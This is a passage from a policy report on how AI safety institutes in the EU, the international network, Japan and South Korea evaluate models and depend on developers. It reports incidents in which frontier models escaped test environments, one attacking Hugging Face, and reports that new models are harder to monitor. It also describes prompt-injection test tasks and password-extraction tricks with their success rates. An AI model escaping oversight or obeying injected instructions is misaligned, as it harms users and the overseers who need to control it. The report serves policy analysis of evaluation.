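Outsourcing shifts some of the dependence, at least for CBRN risks. The Commission pays the contractors, so they do not need a developer's money for this work. But the Commission now relies on the research community around the American developers for its ideas about what makes an answer dangerous. SecureBio (2026) describes the contract as its second major government award for biological evaluations, after one from CAISI. If European and American tests for biological risk later give similar results, that may be partly because the same people designed both.

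The Commission's tender, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, limits this dependence by requiring contractors to develop some evaluation tools that are private to the Commission. The Office could therefore keep using them with other staff or contractors after the contract ends. It also takes part in the workshops that set the risk thresholds. In PAAI's terms, the Office can keep framework authority while the contractors supply content, but only if it has enough specialists of its own to disagree with them. Forty people may be enough for that, though they also have to read companies' documents, answer complaints and prepare legal cases.

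### The first requests

In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, an explanation for companies, the European Commission played down the change in August. It called informal compliance talks its "first tool of choice" and said it would intensify them. It said the formal powers were for cases where talks were not enough.

The Office used one of these powers within the month, sending its first binding requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some covered safety, security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models on sale. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Other requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data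 and had not taken part in the informal talks.

The Commission then turned to the summer's hacking incidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of their tests. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the Office had sent both companies further questions on 6 November (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were responsible. It also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

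Virkkunen said that the companies had been reporting incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing. This is a problem for an oversight system that begins with written questions, because developers cannot disclose what they have not noticed.

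Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. There is no public sign that the Office has used Article 92 to evaluate any model. In an open letter in November, several campaign groups urged EU leaders to follow up the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also complained that the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations, which the EU has little capacity to check.

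ENISA's access to Mythos 5 came from negotiations that began before the powers applied. The new law may have helped to conclude them, but nobody involved has said so.

### Mythos 5.1 and the limits of the EU market

In September, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. If the AI Office had demanded access then, Anthropic's lawyers would have had a good argument for refusing.

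Articles 91 and 92 apply to the "provider" of the model concerned. The definition that Springlex attaches to Article 91 says a provider is someone who develops a model and "places it on the market", which in the Act means making it available on the EU market for the first time. Anthropic is clearly the provider of the Claude models it sells in Europe. But if no one in Europe can get Mythos 5.1, Anthropic is arguably not its provider, in which case the Commission would have nobody to address the demand to.

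The Commission could reply that its authority begins before a model is sold. Developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. The July regulation also allows it to stop a model from reaching the market, which would make little sense if its authority began only once the model was on the market. These points are strong if a developer plans a European launch, but weaker if it doesn't. The July regulation also ranks below the Act, so it can't extend the Act's scope.

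Anthropic's case depends on geography, because the Act's exemption for research would not help it much here. The Act's preamble, as quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act* (2024), excludes models used "for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping activities" before they go on the market, but American organisations were already using Mythos 5.1 in their work.

In the hacking incidents, the models were in testing, so the research exemption matters much more. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers say the Act does not cover such models at all. A Commission official told the same outlet that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face. EU competition law covers some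 foreign conduct because of its effects in Europe, but the AI Act ties a developer's duties to supplying a model, and a model that breaks into a European company's servers has not been supplied to anyone.

A more promising argument is based on the models already on sale. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the company uses the same procedures for the models it sells in Europe, the Commission can reasonably ask how those procedures failed. This would justify requesting documents, including those about an unreleased model. It would not obviously justify demanding to test that model, because Article 92 gives access only to the model under evaluation.

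The EU's power to evaluate models probably does not cover a model that its developer keeps entirely out of Europe. A small trial with a few European banks might be enough to change that, even without a public release, because the definition of a provider includes those who supply models free of charge. It is less clear whether ENISA's copy of Mythos 5 brings that model under the power, since Anthropic could argue that it gave the model to a public agency for defence and did not put it on the market. No court has ruled on any of these questions.

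The gap matters because developers hold back the models they consider most dangerous, which are the ones the Office has most reason to test. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine models that a company uses only internally, because a model can do harm without being sold. The EU would probably have to amend the Act to give the Office the power to examine such models.

Even a clear legal right to test a model might not settle a dispute involving the US government. If the US government repeated its June order against foreign access while the Commission was demanding to test the same model, Anthropic would have to disobey one of them. A fine requires intent or negligence and must be proportionate, and it is uncertain whether a US order would excuse Anthropic. The Commission could also take the model off the European market, but that would not give its testers access to it.

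## The joint tests run by the international network of institutes

An institute that cannot make a developer share its models can still test models that anyone can download, and it can split the work with other institutes. The Network has published three joint exercises: a pilot in November 2024, a test in ten languages alongside a cybersecurity test in February 2025, and tests of AI agents in July 2025. The institutes mainly wanted to learn how to test together and treated the scores as secondary. Most of this work needed no developer's cooperation, so the exercises are useful for examining other kinds of dependence, such as reliance on borrowed questions or on whichever institute runs the models.

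### The November 2024 pilot

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot in October and November 2024, with advice from the other members. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three public benchmarks (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). GSM8K consists of school maths word problems. SQuAD2.0 contains questions about short texts, including some that cannot be answered from the text, to test whether a model makes things up. MMMLU tests general knowledge in 14 languages.

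The pilot tested an American model on American benchmarks. OpenAI created GSM8K and MMMLU, and researchers at Stanford University created SQuAD2.0. MMMLU is a translation of an older American test whose subjects include US history and US foreign policy.

The institutes ran the joint tests with Moonshot, from Singapore, and Inspect, from the British institute. Both packages send questions to a model, record its answers and score them. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that they also come with many public benchmarks installed. This saves a new institute a lot of work, but it may also steer the institute towards those benchmarks. Even a country that writes its own testing software can end up using it to run other people's questions.

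The Network acknowledged that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but the three institutes still got different scores from the same model. For GSM8K, each institute showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore's first result was 89.9 per cent, against 94.8 for Britain and 96.4 for the United States. The teams compared code and logs and traced the gap to how each program picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much text it let the model write. Corrections raised Singapore's score to 96.2 per cent, but an institute working alone might well have published the wrong figure.

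On SQuAD2.0, the model scored 82.7 in the American team's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's, but this time no team had made a mistake. The American team had asked the model to reason before answering and had spent longer refining its prompts. A gap of nine points could easily reverse a comparison between two models, so an institute that relies on another's published score also relies on that institute's prompts.

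Only the American institute ran MMMLU. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. The worked examples were all in English, which may have lowered the scores in the other languages. The institutes concluded that they needed help from native speakers. Kenya was already a member of the Network, but Adan and colleagues found no record of African participation in the analysis.

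### Ten languages in February 2025

The next exercise tested whether the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The models tested were Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2 27B. Britain led the parallel cybersecurity test, and France contributed its own benchmark to it.

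A full set for one language had 699 prompts. MLCommons, an industry consortium based in California whose founders included Google, wrote 400 of them, on privacy, intellectual property, and violent and non-violent crime. Another 251 came from Meta's CyberSecEval and were designed to trick the model into ignoring its instructions, for example by revealing a password. The remaining 48 came from AnswerCarefully, a Japanese dataset from the National Institute of Informatics. The two American sources supplied 93 per cent of the prompts.

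The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the translations. Singapore's institute then ran the tests in all ten languages on Moonshot, chose the automated judge and wrote the guide for human annotators. Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin on their own systems.

Annotators found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Most languages scored slightly below English. The tricks from CyberSecEval worked best, especially outside English. In Japan's analysis, they succeeded against one model 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other. These figures come from a single run per language, and most languages had few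 annotators.

Translating the prompts changed what they tested. Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese and Farsi, had a prompt meant to tempt the model into infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired under Canadian law in 2016. Replacing American questions with Japanese ones does little for Telugu speakers. One Telugu prompt asked whether a man in Yokohama was the biological parent of someone called Mika, and the model gave an incomprehensible answer about a film star.

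The models sometimes answered Cantonese prompts in another language. One replied to half of the prompts entirely in English and to another 42 per cent entirely in Mandarin. Neither developer listed Cantonese as a supported language, so the exercise showed a real limitation of using these models in Hong Kong, but perhaps did not measure their safeguards.

The marking rules also caused problems. One model gave usable instructions for faking a video of a public figure to spread false news, but added a warning. Under the guide, the Canadian annotator had to mark this as acceptable, and did so while questioning the rule. Vij and colleagues elsewhere criticise the automated judge for accepting harmful answers that begin with a warning, but some of that leniency may come from the instructions people gave it. The participants had some influence on the rules, as their discussions led to a new "not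 applicable" label for answers that fitted neither category.

### AI agents in July 2025

An AI agent is a model that can use tools, such as email or a web browser, to carry out a task. The July exercise had two parts. Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the one on cyber attacks. The American institute did not take part.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes three kinds of task in Singapore's part. In the first, the user openly asked the agent to do something harmful, such as find a fake passport. In the second, the request was harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send someone the user's money or data. In the third, the request was harmless but easy to handle carelessly, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contains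 a password. The tools were simulated, so no real money or data was at risk.

The institutes tested English and eight other languages. They had dropped Cantonese and Malay and added Hindi. Most of the tasks came from public benchmarks, which Singapore adapted.

| Source of the tasks | Number of tasks | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 32 | Gray Swan AI (American) and the British institute |
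| Agent-SafetyBench | 31 | Tsinghua University, Beijing |
| InjecAgent | 25 | University of Illinois |
| ToolEmu | 25 | University of Toronto and Stanford University |
| BrowserART | 18 | Scale AI (American) and partners |
| AgentDojo | 13 | ETH Zurich |
| New tasks | 10 | Kenya's institute |
| HarmBench | 4 | Center for AI Safety (American) and partners |

The numbers add up to 158, although Seah and colleagues give 156 per language. American teams, alone or with foreign partners, made about two-thirds of the tasks, a much smaller share than in February. Tsinghua supplied a fifth, though China is not in the Network. This variety may be due more to a shortage of tests than to policy, since few for agents were public and the institutes used what they could find.

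The larger agent passed only 46 per cent of its tasks on average across languages, and the smaller one 23 per cent. Pass rates were slightly higher in English overall, but only because of the larger model. These figures overstate the danger, because an agent could also fail through incompetence. About 30 per cent of the harmless tasks in English failed because the agent could not carry them out. Translation made this worse, since a tool could stop working if a name was translated in the task but not in the tool. A few agents also recognised that they were in a simulation, and one made up a false identity while warning against doing so in real life.

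In the cybersecurity part, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office tested two open-weight models on puzzles in which an agent must break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text. They used 40 puzzles from Stanford's Cybench benchmark and 79 from Princeton's Intercode. The Cybench code was a version from CAISI, the US government institute, which therefore supplied part of the test without taking part in the exercise.

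The three teams varied one setting at a time to see what affected the score. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference. Raising the randomness of the answers lowered one model's score but not the other's. One model reached its text limit in about 81 per cent of its failures on Cybench, but doubling the limit barely helped, so the model was probably repeating the same steps. A small institute can use these findings to save money by setting lower limits.

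The choice of benchmark affected the results more than any setting did, partly because Cybench is harder than Intercode. Whoever picks the benchmark therefore has more influence on the headline figure than the engineers who run it, which is a good reason to separate authority over test design from control of the machines.

### What open-weight models made possible

The pilot teams could compare their code line by line because they could all run Llama 3.1. For the same reason, Australia and Japan could repeat parts of Singapore's work in February. In July, France tested a model on its own machines. No developer could withdraw access halfway through or ask to read the report first. Singapore also put the February prompts on a public website, so outsiders can repeat much of that test.

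An open-weight model still costs money to run. The parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 800 gigabytes at standard precision, more than eight of the usual 80-gigabyte AI chips can hold. Gemma 2 27B is far smaller, and a university department could run it.

The Network's exercises also avoided the problems that caused the disputes of 2026, so they gave the institutes no practice in negotiating early access or guarding a dangerous model. The larger agent in July was a closed model, but Seah and colleagues do not name it or any other model in that exercise.

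The February report names the two models tested but does not reveal which got which score. A Malaysian ministry choosing between Gemma and Mistral would learn that one was noticeably less safe, but not which one. It could find out by repeating the Network's test. Leaving the scores unattributed may have made it easier for the nine participants to agree on a text. The omission also shows that institutes can withhold results even when no developer is in a position to object.

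### Who ran the tests

Adan and colleagues used the published reports to code each institute's role in each exercise. This gave 29 records, because the US institute was absent from the last exercise. The table shows the totals.

| Institute | Exercises it led or co-led | Exercises in which it ran models | Exercises in which it led or designed new parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
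| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every institute that led a joint test also ran models in it. Singapore has no frontier developer of its own, but it has had more say over the Network's joint tests than any other member except Britain. This complicates the idea that Americans control evaluation.

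Kenya's role grew over time. In February 2025 its staff marked the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis. In July they wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, the only tasks written specially for the exercise, and the simulated tools they needed. Singapore then ran the tasks on Moonshot and supplied the scoring rules. Four non-leading institutes contributed substantially to the July design, and only Kenya among them had no record of running a model. In the PAAI framework's terms, Kenya had content authority but not framework authority.

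Canada's record is similar. In February it translated prompts, marked answers and wrote the chapters on Cantonese and Farsi. In July it did the same for Farsi and helped analyse the cyber tests. Canada is a rich country with many AI researchers, so lack of money cannot fully explain who runs the models.

Adan and colleagues warn that institutes with no recorded role may still have had one, and that the reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than anyone else's. For the pilot, seven of the ten institutes have no recorded role because the report names only the three leaders. The documents also do not show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models. Some institutes may have preferred to specialise. Japan ran its own tests in February but in July is recorded only as translating, marking and checking, and it is unlikely to have lost the ability to run a model in those five months.

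The division of work, whoever chose it, affects what Kenya's institute could do alone. If Kenya's government asked next year whether a new model would help fraudsters in Nairobi, the institute would have ten tasks of its own, but it would have to find computers and a scoring method. It has no documented right to reuse those from July.

### Where automated judges went wrong

Both later exercises used automated judges and compared their verdicts with those of human annotators. In February the judge and the humans disagreed most often on Japanese (18.9 per cent), followed by Telugu (15.0), Mandarin (10.6), Farsi (8.9), French (8.3) and Korean (6.7). The other four languages, including Kiswahili, were at 5 per cent or below. The low figure for Cantonese overstates the judge's accuracy, because Canada did not use the CyberSecEval prompts, which caused the most disagreement in the languages that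 had them. The Farsi figure has the same problem.

Annotators also recorded whether each answer was a refusal, and some of their disagreements with the judge were about this rather than about harm. In some languages, refusals were hard for a machine to detect. Models tended to avoid blunt refusals in Japanese, Korean, Farsi and French, as polite speakers do. In Farsi, the judge detected a refusal only if it came at the beginning of the answer. It also missed a Kiswahili refusal that opened with "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't").

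Japan's institute published a breakdown for 800 Japanese answers to the MLCommons prompts. The judge and the humans differed on 218 of them. In 159 of these cases, both rated the answer acceptable and differed only on whether it was a refusal. In the other 59, the judge accepted answers that the humans found unacceptable. The humans had rejected 111 answers in all, so the judge missed more than half of them. The institute still saw promise in the judge as a screening tool because it never rejected an answer that the humans accepted, but this seems generous, since a screening tool is supposed to catch unacceptable answers.

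Disagreement was higher in July, ranging from 15 to 36 per cent across languages for one judge and from 23 to 41 per cent for the other. In most categories it was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The second judge's developer claims support only for English, so its poor results are not very surprising. Both judges were usually more lenient than humans. In one case, they classed a request for an agent to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In Mandarin, both were stricter than humans.

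Part of the increase may come from better procedure. In February the annotators could see the judge's verdict while they worked, which probably made them agree with it more often. In July Singapore kept the verdicts on a separate sheet. The tasks were also harder to judge, because annotators had to review everything the agent did as well as its final answer.

Adan and colleagues observe that the scoring in July worked worst for the languages of participants with the least control over the infrastructure. Kenya had no record of running models, and no Indian institute took part. They add that the records cannot show that one caused the other.

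The February results are hard to reconcile with the claim that a country's control over a test makes the scoring in its language more reliable. Japan co-led that test, translated the AnswerCarefully prompts and ran the models itself, yet Japanese had the highest disagreement of any language. Kenya had much less control, and Kiswahili was among the languages with the lowest disagreement. By July, Japan had a smaller role and Japanese was no longer among the languages with the most disagreement, while Kenya had a larger role and Kiswahili was now among them. If control made scoring more reliable, Japanese should have done worse in July and Kiswahili better. The models, judges and tasks all changed between the two exercises, so this comparison proves little by itself, but it doesn't support the claim.

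Other causes seem more likely. The judge models were trained on less Telugu and Kiswahili than French, and translation errors add to the confusion. The human reviewers are also an imperfect standard. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and one sometimes reversed an earlier decision. A single person marked all the Farsi answers in February.

Control over the test matters more once someone has noticed a fault. In July, French staff thought the judge's instructions were badly designed because they required it to identify the type of task, which the organisers already knew. France's institute rewrote the instructions and tried them out on a model it hosted itself. Kenyan annotators could report that a judge had misread a Kiswahili refusal, but there is no record that they could change the judge and rerun the test.

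Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant lead at least one category of harm, including its scoring, and that organisers check automated judges separately in every language. Checking the judges would take little extra work, because the institutes already have thousands of human verdicts to compare them with. It would also help countries outside the Network.

### Since the agent tests

Adan and colleagues found no further joint exercise by the whole Network up to October 2026. Singapore and South Korea have followed up the agent tests together. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the two institutes tested whether agents leak data when nobody is attacking them, using 12 routine office tasks such as setting up a new employee. For example, an agent might fail to recognise a password as sensitive or send internal information to an outsider. The idea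 came from the July exercise, in which agents mishandled sensitive data during harmless tasks. South Korea had only run variations on Singapore's test in July, so it seems to have gained a larger role by working with one partner instead of eight.

The Network as a whole has moved towards written guidance. Its 2026 guide, which leaves out safeguards and agents, is closer to the pilot's simple capability benchmarks than to the 2025 exercises. Members plan more guidance, particularly on agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

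Guidance is cheaper than joint testing and reaches evaluators outside the Network. But it is less useful to an institute that has never run a large test. Such an institute learns more from comparing its logs with someone else's, as Singapore did in the pilot. If guidance replaces the joint tests, Kenya's institute will have fewer chances to move from writing tasks to running them.

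## Japan and South Korea, where institutes work beside domestic developers

Japan and South Korea have the computers, the engineers and the companies training their own large language models that Kenya's institute lacks. These companies can lend an institute experts, write test questions in the national language and supply models outside American control. But the institute may come to depend on the companies whose models it has to test, while the government spends heavily to make these companies succeed.

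### Japan's money and staff

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) opened in February 2024. Twelve ministries and agencies and five public research bodies participate, according to Japan AISI's *Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI)* (2026). Its secretariat sits inside IPA, a public IT agency that answers to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and the Digital Agency. The staff are legally IPA employees. Japan AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) calls the institute a "virtual organization" and says its many layers of governance make it slow.

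The institute had 35 staff in December 2025, 20 of them full-time. A draft plan from Japan's Cabinet Office for strengthening the institute, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), lists 31 staff, including people who also hold posts at IPA or at Riken, a national research institute. The government gave J-AISI ¥380 million in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024 and ¥8.8 billion in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025. At the plan's exchange rate, the second sum is about £44 million, not far below the British institute's yearly budget. But supplementary budgets are one-off, and some of the money pays another public institute to study robots that work alongside people. In December 2025 the ruling Liberal Democratic Party asked for a steady annual grant.

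J-AISI has had more trouble finding people than money. Under the plan, it would have 60 staff by March 2027 and 100 two years later. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wants 200, to match Britain. The Cabinet Office says the British institute has more than 200 people, including 90 specialists, about twice The New York Times' figure. J-AISI blames its hiring difficulties on a national shortage of specialists and limits on public-sector pay. The Cabinet Office has asked ministries to lend it 13 officials for a year or two. Ten would handle administration, foreign liaison, industry guidelines or surveys, so they would add little capacity for testing models.

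### Staff on loan from companies

Companies also lend staff to Japan AISI (J-AISI), on terms set out in its guide for applicants, *AISI採用、出向ガイド* (2025). IPA signs a contract with the company and pays it the secondee's salary at IPA's rates. A full-time secondee returns to the company one day a month to report on the work and learn what the company needs. Specialists can come for just two or three days a week. According to the guide, the employer benefits from up-to-date information, within the limits of confidentiality, and from the chance to propose what J-AISI should build, although J-AISI decides whether to build it.

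Under the guide, secondees have a duty of confidentiality, and their employer may not bid for contracts on the work they handle, though it may bid for the institute's other contracts. The guide has no rule on whether a secondee may help test their employer's models, and it doesn't say how many of the 35 staff come from companies. Even if a secondee leaked no test questions, knowing which harms the institute plans to score next year would help a developer. The EU's July regulation at least requires the Commission to consider such ties when it appoints outside experts.

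The institute's leaders have outside posts too. The director, Akiko Murakami, is also an executive vice president of the insurer Sompo Holdings, though working for an insurer poses less of a conflict than working for a model developer would. One of her deputies, Satoshi Sekine, is a professor at the large language model centre of the National Institute of Informatics (NII), which develops its own Japanese model. In a career slide in *「生成AIの安全性ベンチマークをAll Japan/One Teamで構築するプロジェクト」ご紹介とお誘い*, Sekine (2025) says that he advises several companies and built training data that 29 companies have licensed. He is open about these ties, and probably few people in Japan know the subject as well. But so many ties to the industry are hard to reconcile with the Cabinet Office's description of J-AISI as a neutral third party.

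### What Japan has tested

By April 2026 J-AISI had evaluated very little by itself. It has described its work so far as mainly making the ruler, with the measuring still to come. The Cabinet Office's plan says the institute lacks the resources to build evaluation tools or carry out evaluations, mostly uses its partner institutes' work, and has therefore produced only guides for companies. J-AISI does not check models for backdoors, deliberate malfunctions or attempts to steer users' opinions.

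This judgement seems to conflict with Japan's record in the joint tests, where it ran two foreign models in Japanese in February 2025. The author list of a Japanese conference paper about the tests, *AISI国際ネットワークにおける共同テスト演習について* (Tsukiji, Kashiwada and colleagues, 2025), helps to explain the difference. Two of the seven authors worked for a private company called SherLOCK, two for the University of Tokyo and one for NII. Only the other two gave J-AISI as an affiliation, and one of them, Murakami, also gave Sompo's insurance company. Japan could clearly run a model, but much of the skill seems to have belonged to the institute's partners.

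The institute's main technical product is an open-source evaluation tool, published with its test data in September 2025. The Japanese electronics group NEC and other contractors built it for J-AISI. The tool sends questions to a company's system and scores the answers. It also includes questions for the company on matters that can't be tested automatically, such as whether it keeps proper records of where its data came from. According to *AISIの活動紹介*, a presentation by the institute's director, Murakami (2026), the institute planned to save effort by reusing existing software, such as Britain's Inspect, for the automated runs and to concentrate on what would set the Japanese tool apart.

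Companies also advise on what the tool should do next, through a task force that about ten of them joined in October 2025. According to Japan AISI's *AIセーフティ評価環境 検討タスクフォース 検討報告書（2025年度版） 概要* (2026), its members include NTT and the SoftBank subsidiary SB Intuitions, both of which develop Japanese language models. This is sensible for a tool that companies use to check themselves, but it becomes a problem if the government later uses the same tool to check them.

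The government intends to check them. Under the Cabinet Office's plan, J-AISI will build its testing facilities in the year to March 2027 and then evaluate whether models help people make chemical or biological weapons, produce deepfakes or infringe copyright. So far, J-AISI has published a tool and several guides, but no results that show how strict it would be with a Japanese company.

### A benchmark by and for developers

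The questions for those evaluations will come largely from JAI-Trust, a project that is writing a Japanese benchmark for safety and security. It began with a meeting of developers and researchers in the summer of 2025, and about 60 people attended its launch that autumn. NII's language model centre paid for most of the first year, and the project has run under J-AISI's name since 2026. The subgroups' leaders come from the NII centre, SB Intuitions and NTT, among others. J-AISI's annual report says the aim is to work out evaluation procedures "from the developer's point of view", and Murakami calls the benchmark the foundation of the institute's future testing.

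In *JAI-Trust*, Sekine (2026) defends the project by arguing that a company will find it difficult to judge its own model by its own standard, or will not be sincere about it, so a wide community should agree on the standard. Rivals working together can stop any one of them from writing questions that favour its own model, but they are less likely to stop each other from leaving out a harm that all their models handle badly. Users, doctors or consumer groups would have more reason to insist on including it.

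METI's plan *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026) calls for two sets of questions and answers, one for training models and one for testing them, and describes the second as closely resembling the first. IPA would pay private companies to write both. If a developer trains a model on the first set, the model should do well on the second, but its score would mainly show that it had learned that kind of question. The score would be much weaker evidence of how the model would respond to a dangerous request that nobody had thought of.

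NII's earlier work shows how strongly such training can affect a model. The institute both builds an open Japanese model and writes safety datasets, according to Japan AISI's *AISIパートナーシップにおけるAIの安全性に係る取組の紹介* (2025). *大規模言語モデルにおける安全性の実現* (Sekine, 2025) reports that the second version of the model answers a request for a brutal way to kill someone with a list of methods. After training on 244 safety examples, it declines in one sentence, and after 900 it apologises and explains why it will not help. This is a real improvement from few examples, but it is also a reason to keep some of the test questions away from everyone who trains models, including the people at NII.

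METI's goals add to the pressure. The ministry wants a stronger J-AISI so that private investment in AI will rise, and the institute's stated purpose is to make Japan the world's easiest country in which to develop and use AI. The ministry also has ¥387.3 billion in the 2026 budget for a new foundation model for robots and other machines, according to the Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*. That is 44 times the sum set aside to strengthen J-AISI. If the institute found a serious fault in that model, it would have to report it to the ministry that paid for the model and oversees the institute's host.

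### South Korea's contest for a national model

South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 inside ETRI, a government-funded electronics research institute under the Ministry of Science and ICT. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the institute a legal basis. Japan's Cabinet Office groups it with the Singaporean and Canadian institutes, which rely on open-source tools and the research community, rather than with the British and American ones, which build testing capacity inside government. The South Korean institute's published tests are the joint exercises and the study of office agents that it ran with Singapore.

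The South Korean government has done its most consequential scoring of Korean models elsewhere. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams to build a national foundation model with public support, including scarce computing power: Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. It planned to eliminate teams through regular evaluations. In the first round, benchmarks counted for 40 points, an expert panel for 35 and users' assessments for 25. The benchmarks combined international tests with one from a Korean state agency.

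The ministry had planned to drop one team in January 2026 but dropped two. It eliminated NC AI because of its score, and Naver Cloud because its model used an image-processing component, including the trained parameters, from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models. Naver replied that it had built the core of the model itself and that developers commonly use outside components. The ministry's experts decided that the model was not original enough to count as Korean.

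Upstage faced a similar accusation when the head of a rival start-up, Sionic AI, claimed that it had derived its model from one by Zhipu, another Chinese developer. Upstage showed critics its training records at a public session, and the accuser apologised. The company settled the matter with its own logs, which outsiders can rarely see, rather than with a test of the finished model. A government that wants to know where a model came from needs this kind of evidence, because two models can give similar answers for many innocent reasons.

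None of this measured safety in any depth. The contest rewarded ability, usefulness and national origin, but a model with all three can still give dangerous advice. The contest also created a potential conflict of interest for the safety institute, because its host, ETRI, belonged to NC AI's consortium, and both the institute and ETRI were under the ministry that ran the contest. There is no sign that this helped NC AI, which lost, but the other four teams could reasonably have objected if the institute had done the scoring.

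### Korean exams and American questions

A country with its own developers and researchers can write test questions that a translation would never contain, whoever runs the test. The best-known Korean example is KMMLU, which Son, Lee and colleagues published in 2024. Its 35,030 multiple-choice questions on 45 subjects all come from Korean exams, whereas earlier Korean benchmarks were mostly translated from English.

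An American safety test can be translated perfectly into Japanese or Korean and still mark correct replies as unsafe if it keeps the American answer key. Suppose it contains the message "I turned 20 last week. Which cheap beer should I buy?" In the United States, where the legal age is 21, a careful model should point out that the user is too young. But people may drink from 20 in Japan, and in South Korea they may buy alcohol from 1 January of the year in which they turn 19. Changing the age in the message to 19 would make the American answer correct in Japan but not in South Korea.

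KMMLU also produced results unfavourable to Korean companies. GPT-4 scored just under 60 per cent and Naver's HyperCLOVA X about 53, even though several of the benchmark's authors worked for Naver. The best open model, trained mainly on English and Chinese, did far better than the open models made for Korean. These scores date from early 2024 and are a poor guide to what models can do now, but they show that a developer's employees can write a test on which a competitor's model beats their employer's. It probably helped that the questions came from existing exams, which gave the authors less freedom to choose easy ones.

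Developers have since become more important in this work. In 2025 LG AI Research led the development of KMMLU-Redux, a revision that removed faulty questions, and KMMLU-Pro, a harder companion based on professional licensing exams. About a month later the science ministry picked LG for the national contest. The revision was useful because wrong answers in a benchmark make its scores less accurate, but somebody other than a competitor should decide which questions are faulty. Japan's exam boards and Korea's licensing bodies could do this, since they don't sell language models.

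### What the domestic industry changes

The domestic industry has given both countries more control over what they test. Japan and South Korea can decide for themselves what counts as a harmful answer instead of borrowing an American definition, and they have people who can notice when a judge misreads a polite refusal. In PAAI's terms, this is a gain in design authority, but much of that authority has gone to developers rather than the institutes. Adan and colleagues require independence from the developer under test, whether that developer is foreign or domestic.

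The industry has done much less about access to the strongest models. On 29 October 2025, J-AISI signed a memorandum with Anthropic to share information and good practice, develop tools and benchmarks together, and discuss where the technology is heading. The Cabinet Office's summary does not mention early access to models. On the same day, Takaichi asked Anthropic's chief executive for more investment in Japan. The Liberal Democratic Party wants developers around the world to commission J-AISI to test their models before release, but Japan has little power to make them do so. Its 2025 AI law requires companies to cooperate with government policy but does not provide for fines.

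Even the domestic companies depend on American ones. Tsuruoka (2025), in *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ*, explains that METI's GENIAC programme subsidises Japanese model makers' computing, including their fees to Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. NEC, which helped build J-AISI's evaluation tool, has a strategic collaboration with Anthropic and is bringing Anthropic's technology to Japanese banks and insurers, Nation Thailand reported in June 2026. An institute that hires NEC to avoid relying on foreign companies therefore still relies on a business partner of one of the developers it most needs to test.

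A domestic industry replaces some dependence on Americans with dependence at home, and leaves the rest in place. The domestic dependence is easier to reduce because doing so does not require permission from Washington. J-AISI could publish its secondees' employers, keep secondees away from tests of those employers' models, and hold back a set of questions that no developer has seen. With about 30 staff, many of them part-time, it would struggle to create such a set without the companies' help.

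## Who writes the tests for Indian and Southeast Asian languages

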